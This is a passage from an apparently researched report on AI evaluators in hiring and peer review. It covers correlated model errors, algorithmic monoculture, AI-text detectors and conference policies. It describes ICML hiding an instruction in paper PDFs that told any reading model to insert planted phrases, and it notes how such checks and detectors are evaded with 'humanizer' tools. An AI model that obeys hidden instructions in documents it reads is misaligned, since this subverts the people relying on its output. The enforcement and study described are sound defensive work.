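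Competition among newcomers has also increased. In Galdin and Silbert's data, workers who had never won a job on the site sent 12.5% of applications before ChatGPT and 20.7% afterwards. But their simulation doesn't predict a large loss for newcomers as a group. In the simulation, hiring shifted mainly from more able to less able workers with the same visible characteristics, and much less between groups whose visible characteristics differed. An able newcomer therefore lost out mainly to less able newcomers who looked the same to the employer. Real employers also gave reputation more weight, which puts able newcomers at a disadvantage against experienced workers too.

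The worst-hit workers in the simulation were both able and expensive. Employers hired those in the top fifth for both ability and cost 24% less often, because these workers could neither show their quality nor compete on price. Weak writers who are good at the job gain, because a clumsy letter no longer keeps them from being hired. The experiment by Cowgill and colleagues suggests that experts who work in a second language may be among them.

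The harm may be greater elsewhere than on Freelancer.com, where employers have unusually detailed records of workers' histories. School leavers, new graduates and university applicants often have no comparable history. Jobs on Freelancer.com are also small, so an employer who chooses badly for a $100 coding task can hire someone else the next week. Replacing a permanent employee is much harder.

In *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, Qian and Yu (2026) analysed mathematically how an employer should respond when applicants differ in how easily they can manipulate what they submit. As those differences grow, the best rule approaches hiring on qualifications and work history alone. That rule would shut out many newcomers, but Qian and Yu found that a second track could recover most of the remaining value in written applications. The employer admits people with strong records directly and offers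 some of the others a chance to qualify through what they submit. The employer has to commit to the rule in advance, so that it can't drop the second track when the first produces enough candidates.

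## When many evaluators make the same mistakes

If one employer's screening model wrongly rejects a good applicant, the applicant can try another employer. Conferences give each paper several reviewers so that one bad review needn't decide the outcome. Both safeguards depend on evaluators making different mistakes. When employers or reviewers rely on similar models, they may all make the same one.

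### Why independent errors cancel

Suppose an evaluator gives the wrong verdict on 20% of submissions. If a wrong verdict counts as 1 and a right one as 0, the evaluator's average error is 0.2. The variance, which measures how far the error on a single submission tends to be from that average, is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

Three evaluators like this also have an average error of 0.2 between them. But if their mistakes are independent, they will rarely all be wrong about the same submission, so the panel's error varies less. For K evaluators who each err at a rate of ε (epsilon), the variance of the panel's average error is

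ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two evaluators' errors. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same submissions.

| Panel | Correlation of errors | Variance of the average error |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | – | 0.160 |
| Three evaluators | 0 | 0.053 |
| Three evaluators | 0.6 | 0.117 |
| A hundred evaluators | 0.6 | 0.097 |

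Averaging the verdicts of three independent evaluators removes two-thirds of the variance. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging removes only about a quarter, and adding 97 more evaluators helps little. The variance cannot fall below ρ × ε(1 − ε), where ρ is the correlation and ε is each evaluator's error rate. Here that limit is 0.096.

The effect on verdicts is similar. A majority of three independent evaluators is wrong about 10% of the time. If the three act as a single evaluator on a random 60% of submissions and judge the rest independently, the correlation is again 0.6 and the majority is wrong 16% of the time.

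A preference for AI writing could be one of these shared mistakes. If every evaluator on a panel overrates AI prose, the panel's average score for it will be too high, however many evaluators there are.

### How alike AI reviews are

Baumann and colleagues tested whether AI reviews resemble each other more than human reviews do. They compared reviews using the same software they had used to compare rewritten papers, which gives two reviews a similarity close to 1 if they discuss similar things in similar language. They used real reviews from ICLR 2026 and reviews they had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 write for the 60 papers from their rewriting experiment.

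| Reviews compared | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Same paper, simulated AI reviews | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Same paper, weaknesses and questions only | 0.658 | 0.835 |
| Different papers, simulated AI reviews | 0.470 | 0.646 (GPT-5.1), 0.553 (Claude) |
| Different papers, real AI reviews | 0.467 | 0.486 |

In the last row, the human column also includes AI-assisted reviews.

Among real reviews, AI reviews are only slightly more alike than other reviews. If both sets of similarities follow a bell curve, a random pair of AI reviews is more alike than a random pair of other reviews about 58% of the time. The gap in similarity halves among reviews of similar length.

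The simulated gap is much larger, partly because every AI review came from the same prompt, which fixed the format. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers, whereas no phrase of that length appeared in more than 1% of the real AI reviews the researchers sampled. Real reviewers presumably used many models and prompts. But a conference that ran its own AI reviewer would probably use one prompt for every paper, so the simulation may be the better guide to official AI reviewing.

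These figures measure language as well as opinion. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared the criticisms themselves, using papers from the Nature family of journals, and found that 20.9% of paired criticisms by two different AI models were similar, against 3.4% for two different people. Two models may agree because both spotted a real flaw, but the overlap means that a second AI review adds less to the first than a second human review would. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that AI reviewers more often complained of missing comparisons with other methods, while human reviewers put more emphasis on computing costs.

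The scores in the 60-paper simulation show a similar pattern. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The correlation between two human reviewers of those papers was 0.14, so an AI reviewer agreed with a person about as well as another person did.

The correlation of 0.49 between the two models' scores is harder to explain away. If the scores were alike only because both models detected the quality that human reviewers also detect, the correlation should equal the product of the models' correlations with human scores, divided by the correlation between human reviewers. GPT-5.1's correlation with human scores was 0.26 and Claude's was 0.12, which gives 0.26 × 0.12 / 0.14, or about 0.22, less than half the observed 0.49. The estimate is rough, with only 60 papers, but it suggests that the models share something people don't, which could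 be a mistake or an insight.

Baumann and colleagues tried to settle this by testing how well human and AI scores predicted acceptance decisions. Human scores did better, with an AUC (area under the curve, the share of pairs of accepted and rejected papers that a score ranks correctly) of 0.822, against 0.710 for AI scores. Among the 1,850 papers with at least two human and two AI reviews, the AUCs were 0.798 and 0.751, so much of the original gap probably came from averaging more human reviews than AI ones.

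The test is also circular. Area chairs read the reviews to decide which papers to accept, so a review can predict a decision because it influenced that decision. *Style over Substance?* avoids part of this problem because its AI reviewers scored 504 papers outside the conference's review process and had no influence on the decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still reached an AUC of 0.71. But the decisions were based on human reviews, so the comparison can't show whether people or models were right about a paper when they disagreed.

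### Models that err alike

Shared mistakes are easier to identify on questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed two public collections of multiple-choice answers, one from 349 models and one from 71. In the smaller collection, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice would produce a match a third of the time. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and would attract people too, so a third is too low a baseline. But more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

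The researchers also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs, and rated some of the pairings themselves for comparison. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. The correlation was only 0.02 higher when both models came from the same company.

The correlation of 0.65 is probably too high. An error here is the difference between a model's rating and a human rating, so a mistaken human rating shifts both models' errors in the same direction. If the human and the two models all made independent mistakes of the same size, the models' measured errors would still have a correlation of 0.5.

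*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a more reliable standard, the majority answer of 100 people. Nine models from seven developers read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs, when fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. By the panel formula, nine evaluators with that correlation reduce the variance only as much as 2.2 independent ones would, and adding more evaluators could never raise that figure above 2.6. People disagreed about many of the sentences, so some of the models' shared "errors" may have been reasonable minority readings. By the same measure, human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on Kohli's three main datasets, so they also shared mistakes,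 but fewer.

Using models from different developers reduces shared mistakes somewhat. On a task of labelling products for online shops, *SynthAVE* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.53 between evaluators from the same model family and 0.34 between evaluators from different families.

Shared mistakes can also look like favouritism. Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine open models mark other models' written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. To measure how alike two models were, they adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

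similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models choose and how confident they are.

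In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues report that all nine evaluators gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. The correlation between similarity and marks remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after they controlled for the accuracy of the model being marked. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

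An evaluator that would make the same mistake itself will accept a wrong answer from another model. The same explanation fits some of the self-preference results on maths and code. An evaluator may therefore not be neutral even if it didn't write the submission. However, the study can't separate the effect of shared mistakes from a preference for familiar phrasing, because the researchers couldn't make one model less similar to another without changing its abilities.

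Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. The models date from 2024 or earlier and the questions were multiple-choice, so the trend may not hold for current models that judge essays or résumés.

### When many employers use one algorithm

Algorithmic monoculture, named after the farming practice of growing a single crop, is when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The obvious danger is that they all fail together when the algorithm is used on an unusual case. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that monoculture can make hiring worse even when nothing unusual happens and the algorithm is better than each employer's own judgement.

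In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates, either with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second must take the algorithm's second choice. With an independent ranking, it might still get its own first choice. Under the conditions of the proof, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in either ranking is better on average than the second choice, so an independent ranking is valuable to the second firm.

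A small calculation shows how both firms can still end up using the algorithm. Three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. A recruiter ranks the best one first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for recruiters and 0.46 for the algorithm. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

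| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm gets a better hire with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, their hires average 61.8, slightly less than the 62.1 they would have averaged with their recruiters.

The loss is tiny, and in this example it disappears if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first 61% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm produces such a loss, but they did not claim that all of them do. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) analyses a related hiring market, finds a limit on the total loss, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that market.

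When evaluators make the same mistakes, some applicants can suffer much more than the average applicant. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject one in five good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, about one good applicant in 3,000 is rejected by all five. If they all use the same algorithm, one in five is. The total number of wrongful rejections is the same in both cases, but with a shared algorithm they fall on the same people.

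*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) discusses Creel's moral objection to monoculture, which is based on the idea that a fair system is one nobody could reasonably reject. On this view, people whom every employer shuts out could reasonably reject monoculture, provided a cheap alternative would reduce such exclusion and not just move it to someone else.

Using different models doesn't fully solve the problem. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all the employers used the same model, three-quarters of applicants would get no interview. When 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants still got none. If each employer had picked applicants at random instead, only 0.3% would have got none.

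However, random selection is a strange ideal, because employers who all judged perfectly would interview the same quarter of applicants and exclude the other 75%. A high exclusion rate can therefore reflect accurate agreement as well as shared mistakes.

A second simulation allowed for this by limiting each employer to one hire. Among the options that used language models, employers did worst when they all shared a single model, hiring fewer of the applicants whom people had rated highest. They did best using the newest model from each company, because those models' greater accuracy outweighed the fact that their errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models.

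Successful applicants did better under a single model, since the same people got several offers and could choose between them. But applying widely helped much less when the same model read every application. An applicant who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as one who sent a single application, compared with seven times as likely when employers chose at random.

Real hiring data show some of this concentration. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by the vendor pymetrics. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% received no recommendations from the algorithms. If each application had independently carried the average 42% risk of rejection, the share would have been about 0.02%, although this calculation ignores that some positions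 were much more selective than others. The researchers estimated that applicants would need to send 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if decisions were independent.

These algorithms scored how applicants played a set of online games. They weren't language models and didn't read résumés. Because pymetrics reused the results for 330 days, one bad session could count against someone at several employers. But the researchers found that every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least one algorithm.

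For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that had sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms. The rejections looked almost exactly as they would if employers had decided independently. But researchers in such experiments usually make their fictitious applicants similar, which gives employers less to agree about. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) adds that racial discrimination by human employers has varied widely from firm to firm, whereas a bias shared by popular models could affect an applicant wherever they apply.

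None of these studies tested whether applicants wrote with AI. If screening models all rate AI writing higher, people who write their own applications would face the same disadvantage at every employer that uses such a model.

### Human reviewers disagree too

A common defence of AI reviewers is that human peer review is already close to random. The best evidence comes from NeurIPS 2021, where the organisers secretly gave a random tenth of the papers to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees reached different decisions on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Random decisions with the same acceptance rate would have differed on 35.1%. One committee rejected about half (50.6%) of the papers that the other accepted.

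Many of these papers were borderline. The rate of inconsistent decisions falls to 16.0% if an ordinary acceptance and a rejection count as agreement whenever at least one of the two committees marked its decision as borderline. In 48% of responses to a follow-up survey, senior reviewers said that the paper was borderline and that there was no real disagreement. Some authors also put more effort into answering the committee that had given them higher scores, which may have skewed the results.

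Disagreement rates look similar in other years. The organisers found 25.9% in a smaller experiment in 2014, and *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimated 20% to 25% for ICLR between 2017 and 2025 from published scores.

*Style over Substance?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores were closer to the average score from a paper's human reviewers than another human reviewer's score was. But this measure rewards caution, because a reviewer who gave every paper a middling score would often be close to the average without telling good papers from bad.

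Baumann and colleagues reply that human errors are spread across people with different expertise and partly cancel, while AI errors are correlated. The NeurIPS data support the claim about human errors. The two committees' average initial scores had a correlation of 0.575. Committees usually had four reviewers, so the correlation between two individual reviewers must have been only about 0.25, because averaging four such scores gives 4 × 0.25 / (1 + 3 × 0.25) = 0.57. Individual human reviewers are very noisy, but averaging their scores removes much of the noise.

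The experiment can't show how often both committees made the same wrong decision. People may share mistakes too, such as undervaluing an unfashionable topic, and the experiment would have counted those as agreement. Consistency doesn't prove accuracy for models either, since a program that accepted the longest papers would make the same decision every time.

Inconsistency among human reviewers at least gives a rejected paper another chance. At NeurIPS, one committee would have accepted 14.9% of the papers that the other rejected. The organisers of the 2014 conference found that more than a third of the rejected papers later appeared in other high-quality venues. If those venues had all relied on the same AI reviewer, a paper that it underrated would probably have received the same low score each time.

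## Detecting AI text and regulating its use

A conference that wants human reviewers has to find out which reviews a model wrote, and a university has the same problem with essays. The best detectors now rarely mistake human writing for AI, but they still miss a good deal of AI text, and even a correct result doesn't show whether the writer broke a rule. Laws mostly regulate the evaluator rather than the writer, to prevent discrimination between groups such as men and women.

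### How detectors work

Most commercial detectors are classifiers. A developer collects texts by people and by models, trains a program to tell them apart, and chooses a threshold above which the program flags a text. According to NeurIPS, Pangram divides a document into windows of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI text. A window counts as AI-generated if the probability exceeds 0.75, and the document's score is the percentage of such windows. A score of 100% therefore means that every window counted as AI-generated, but a person may still have written many of the words.

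Other detectors rely on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Text written by one model tends to be predictable to others, so low perplexity suggests an AI writer. But some people also write predictable prose, which these detectors can mistake for AI text.

Peer review allows a third method, because the organisers have the paper as well as the review. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Anchor, in which a model writes its own review of the paper. Anchor flags the suspect review if its similarity to the model's review exceeds a threshold.

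The newest approach is to ask a leading chatbot whether a person or an AI wrote the text. Earlier models did this badly, but the latest ones do it about as well as trained detectors.

### How many honest writers get flagged

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. Teachers and editors usually want to know something else, which is how likely a flagged writer is to be innocent. That also depends on how many people used AI in the first place. If *s* is the share of texts that are AI-generated, *f* the false-positive rate and *t* the share of AI texts that the detector catches, then

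share of flagged writers who are honest = f(1 − s) / [f(1 − s) + ts]

The table applies this to 10,000 essays and a detector that catches 90% of AI text.

| Essays that are AI-generated | False-positive rate | Honest writers flagged | AI texts caught | Honest share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 80 | 1,800 | 4% |
| 2% | 1% | 98 | 180 | 35% |
| 20% | 0.02% | 2 | 1,800 | 0.1% |
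| 2% | 0.02% | 2 | 180 | 1% |

If a detector has a false-positive rate of 1%, a flag is fairly strong evidence of cheating in a class where a fifth of students cheat, but weak evidence in a class where almost nobody does. If the rate is 0.02%, a flag is strong evidence in both classes.

The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of texts per person. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* points out that university applicants submit several essays, any of which could be wrongly flagged. The study also found that the false-alarm rate of the detector GPTZero rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" verdicts and low-confidence results as AI. If the rate rose from 0.1% to 1% per essay, an honest applicant's chance of at least one flag across five essays would rise from 0.5% to 4.9%.

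### What recent tests found

Text written before ChatGPT offers the cleanest test of false positives, because no chatbot could have produced it. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) ran the detector Pangram on 5,000 abstracts that PNAS published between 2009 and 2018. It flagged one as AI-written. Given the sample size, the true false positive rate could be as high as 0.11%, which is still low.

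Pangram did much worse at catching AI text. The researchers had each of 23 models reduce abstracts to their key points and write new abstracts from those points. Pangram classified 6.5% of GPT-5's versions as fully human-written, and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a 2026 model from Meta. It also missed more rewrites in the health sciences (45%) than in the social sciences (27%). Pangram has since replaced the version the researchers tested, so the newer one may do better.

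New models are a problem for any detector trained on old ones. Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors and set each to flag 1% of human abstracts. One trained on Meta's earlier models caught only 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Running 23 detectors together, one for each model, caught nearly all the AI rewrites but flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. If the detectors' errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 21% (1 − 0.99²³), so the errors were correlated, which meant fewer human abstracts were wrongly flagged. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

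Detectors also differ in their results. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram and GPTZero gave different verdicts on 118 of 1,000 news articles. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked Pangram first of seven detectors and found that Originality.ai caught more AI text but also flagged more human writing. One product's error rate is therefore a poor guide to another's.

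In *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2026) traces the common claim that detectors discriminate against people who write in a second language partly to a 2023 Stanford study. That study used 91 essays from an English test and didn't include the detector Pangram. She cites an October 2026 audit in which Pangram flagged none of 15,420 documents by students writing in English as a second language. Pangram ran the audit itself, so it is weaker evidence than an outside test would be, but its sample is far larger than the Stanford study's.

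AI-assisted text is harder to judge because people disagree about what a detector should do with it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but 64% of them after a model lightly edited them. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, it flagged 80% of the edited versions. Yet when the NeurIPS organisers had GPT-5.5 proofread or lightly copy-edit ten human passages, Pangram flagged none. The instructions probably explain much of the difference. A model that isn't told to correct only errors may rewrite most of the sentences, and Pangram is meant to detect who wrote the words, so a student who asked only for a "polish" could have their essay flagged.

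People can easily hide their AI use with a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites text to avoid detection. In the same study, Pangram and GPTZero each missed more than 96% of AI-written abstracts after they were run through one.

### Detecting AI-written reviews

Yu and colleagues built the main benchmark for detecting AI-written peer reviews, published at ICLR 2026. It contains 788,984 reviews and pairs human reviews with reviews of the same papers by five models from 2024. They tested 18 open-source detectors, setting the thresholds on ICLR reviews and using human reviews from before ChatGPT for the main tests. The table shows the share of AI-written reviews that the two best methods caught.

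| Writer of the review | Binoculars, 0.1% target | Anchor, 0.1% target | Binoculars, 1% target | Anchor, 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 64% | 45% | 89% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | 60% | 86% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 60% | 77% | 82% |

Binoculars is a detector based on perplexity. The targets are false-positive rates, and a large conference would care most about the stricter one. Among 60,000 human-written reviews, a rate of 1% means 600 false accusations, while 0.1% means 60.

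Both methods did poorly on reviews of mixed authorship. At the strict setting, they flagged no more than 2.5% of human reviews that GPT-4o had edited, even extensively, except that Anchor caught 61% of those edited at the maximum level. When a model wrote a full review from a person's bullet points, Anchor caught about 6%. Yu and colleagues consider this acceptable because the criticisms came from a person. But the review could look much the same if the reviewer got the bullet points from a chatbot.

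The benchmark didn't include commercial detectors, and the open-source ones it tested are now a poor guide to what detectors can do. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested recent chatbots on 36,427 documents, including peer reviews and student essays. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts. Carbon flagged one of the 9,687 human texts, and Pangram flagged none. One of the researchers works at Pangram, but the result hardly favours the company, since it shows that a general-purpose chatbot can match its product.

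The models were also asked who had come up with the ideas, which is closer to what a teacher or conference organizer wants to know. Claude Fable 5.2 answered correctly 97% of the time on a smaller sample. The hardest case was when a person had written up a model's ideas in their own words. Six leading models' accuracy on that case ranged from 30% to 98%. The texts were stories, so the results may not carry over to reviews or coursework.

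A conference that tried this on its reviews would also risk exposing its anonymous reviewers. With a similar prompt, Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous ICML reviews from 2020, none of which had ever been public.

### What the conferences did

Three conferences used detection in 2026, and they differed most in what they accepted as proof.

ICLR used detectors to decide which papers and reviews people should examine more closely. Its organisers announced that they would reject papers with extensive, undisclosed AI use, but only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as false claims or references to papers that don't exist. For reviews, they asked area chairs to treat the two detectors' flags as one consideration in judging quality, because they did not want to punish reviewers who had used a model to write up a sound judgement.

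Invented references turned out to be the most useful evidence. ICLR ran software that checked every reference against databases and the web. The software made many mistakes, for example when authors had translated a foreign title, so at least three people examined each paper before the organisers rejected it, and authors could appeal. Checking references catches only careless authors, but an invented reference is better proof than a detector's score because anyone can check it and it is a fault whether a person or an AI wrote the paper.

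The NeurIPS position-paper track relied on Pangram much more heavily. The organisers rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of submissions, and asked for proof that the listed authors had done the substantial writing in another 123. They first reduced Pangram's windows to about 100 words, so that one AI-written sentence would be less likely to get a long passage flagged. They then rejected 77 papers because Pangram found AI text in at least 90% of the windows. The other 101 had lower scores but also some further evidence against them, such as an author who had declared no AI use or had another paper rejected. The organisers offered no normal right of appeal for any of the 178.

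As a check, the organisers had run Pangram, with its default windows, on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, and none scored 50% or more. That result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 1.9%, but the larger PNAS test, which used the same version of Pangram, makes a rate that high unlikely. It is less certain that Pangram distinguishes permitted from prohibited editing in the same way as the rule, because the organisers tested that on only ten passages.

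Authors who could appeal had to supply a version history showing their paper before and after AI edits, with an analysis proving that the model had added no new substance. This moved the burden of proof to the authors, and someone who had followed the rules but kept no drafts would have had little evidence to offer.

ICML's stricter policy banned AI in reviewing, and even its permissive one didn't let a model assess the paper or draft the review. ICML says it enforced the ban by checking reviews for planted phrases rather than for a writing style. The organisers compiled 170,000 phrases, picked two at random for each paper, and added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, telling any model to include both in its review. If a reviewer gave the PDF to a chatbot and submitted the answer, the two phrases would usually appear.

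The chance of picking any particular pair is below one in ten billion, so an honest reviewer would almost never use both by accident. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, and a person checked every case. Rao, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2025) had developed the statistical test in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* to make no assumptions about how people write, so reviewers with formulaic prose or imperfect English are no more likely than others to be wrongly flagged.

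The organisers found that 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI had used it in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. Of these reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, meaning authors who review in return for having their own paper considered. The conference rejected the 497 papers they represented, roughly 2% of all submissions. It also deleted the AI-written reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of theirs. The rejections were harsh on co-authors, who lost a paper because of a review they hadn't written.

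The 1% is a minimum. In the organisers' tests, most models reproduced the phrases in more than 80% of attempts, but anyone who knew about the trick could remove the instruction, and the trick was public for almost the whole review period. A reviewer could also avoid detection by rewriting the chatbot's answer.

### Why reviewers broke a ban they had accepted

ICML applied its ban on using language models only to reviewers who had chosen it or said that either policy was acceptable. Even so, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that in an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using a model. The survey had 1,486 responses from more than 17,000 reviewers, and people who broke the rules may have been less willing to answer.

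Part of the reason may be that some people accepted the ban mainly to keep AI out of the reviews of their own papers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that authors could insist on reviewers who didn't use AI, but only if the authors who reviewed were willing to follow the ban too. In a survey of 74 past reviewers, about half wanted this protection for their own papers, while only about 40% strongly preferred the ban as reviewers.

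Habit and workload then made the rule hard to follow. A chatbot saves reviewers hours, and a poor review harms strangers rather than the reviewer. About 70% of respondents said they were likely to use a model to polish their text, and about 40% said that losing this help would hamper them or might make them stop reviewing.

Dudík found that even under the permissive policy, 36.5% of reviewers admitted using AI in at least one way it prohibited. The conference had assigned some papers and reviewers to the policies at random, and the choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions. But because so many reviewers broke the policy they were given, the experiment compares two sets of instructions and can't show what would happen if reviewers actually stopped using AI.

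Baumann and colleagues call the ICML policy impossible to enforce. That seems right for private use, such as asking a chatbot what is wrong with a paper and then writing the review by hand. But the marked PDFs show that a conference can catch the crudest violations with very little risk to innocent reviewers, at least until everyone knows to look for the mark.

ICLR relied on its disclosure rule for the 2027 conference. Jessica reports that about half of the reviews of her submissions had Pangram scores above 50%. This is one researcher's experience, and it doesn't show how many of those reviewers disclosed their AI use.

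### False accusations in schools and hiring

Teachers seldom have evidence of AI use as good as a hidden phrase. In May 2023, an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted students' essays into ChatGPT, asked whether it had written them, and withheld grades based on its answers. ChatGPT could not reliably identify text it had written. The university later cleared several of the students, and one admitted using ChatGPT.

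Asking an AI model whether a text is AI-written is more defensible now that leading models detect AI text well, but a good detector doesn't settle an individual dispute. In 2026 the literary magazine *Granta* asked Claude whether AI had written a story, after readers had accused it of being AI-generated. The story was up for a prize, and Desai and colleagues note that the organisers cleared the author and the story went on to win. The organisers haven't published their evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether they or the accusers were wrong. For the same reason, nobody has a reliable count of falsely accused students. A student with saved drafts can at least show how an essay developed.

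A recruiter who thinks a cover letter sounds like ChatGPT can reject it without proving that the applicant used AI or telling them why they were rejected. Surveys in which hiring managers say they reject AI-written applications come mostly from companies that sell résumé builders or recruiting software. They rely on managers' own reports and don't check whether the rejected applicants had used AI.

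Better evidence comes from Freelancer.com, where employers began to give less weight to tailored letters, even those written without the site's AI tool. Workers who wrote their letters entirely by themselves therefore benefited less from the effort.

### The law on AI screening and grading

The European Union's AI Act treats certain hiring and education systems as high-risk, including those that analyse CVs or evaluate school exams (Euronews, 2025). Companies that supply such systems will have to manage the risks these systems pose, keep records and make human oversight possible. Organisations that use them will also have duties. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) cautions that not every AI system in employment or education counts as high-risk.

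Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July and postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Until then, applicants in the EU have to rely on older anti-discrimination laws and on data-protection law, which restricts important decisions made without any human involvement.

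The United States has no equivalent national law, so the rules depend on where the job is. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to software that replaces or substantially assists an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must test the software for bias every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups and required them to tell people when they use it. California's civil-rights regulations have covered automated hiring systems since October 2025 and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years.

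### What a bias audit measures

New York's auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. They compare sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of these. The law sets no pass mark, but American employers often use 0.8, a rule of thumb from federal guidance.

An evaluator can do well on this test while strongly favouring people who used a particular writing tool. In the invented example below, the evaluator selects 30% of applicants who used the tool and 10% of those who didn't, and men use the tool more often than women.

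| Group | Applicants | Used the favoured tool | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 300 | 110 | 22% |
| Women | 500 | 200 | 90 | 18% |

The impact ratio for women is 18 / 22 = 0.82, just above the usual benchmark. For applicants without the tool it is 10 / 30 = 0.33, but no auditor calculates that, because people who write their own résumés aren't a protected group. If men and women had used the tool equally often, the ratio for women would have been a perfect 1.

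The preference could still become a legal problem if a protected group uses AI less. Older applicants are one possibility. New York's audits wouldn't detect a disadvantage to them because the audits don't cover age, but a court might. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, who says he was rejected for more than 100 jobs, alleges that Workday's screening software discriminates by race, age and disability. A federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants over 40 across the country. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, and Workday denies it.

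## Correcting the evaluator

A ban on AI writing doesn't change the evaluator's preferences. To correct for them, an employer or conference has to change how the evaluator works or what it reads, or let people overrule it. Most remedies researchers have tried require few resources, and some cut measured bias by more than half. Few of the tests checked whether the evaluator also made better choices.

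### Instructions and votes

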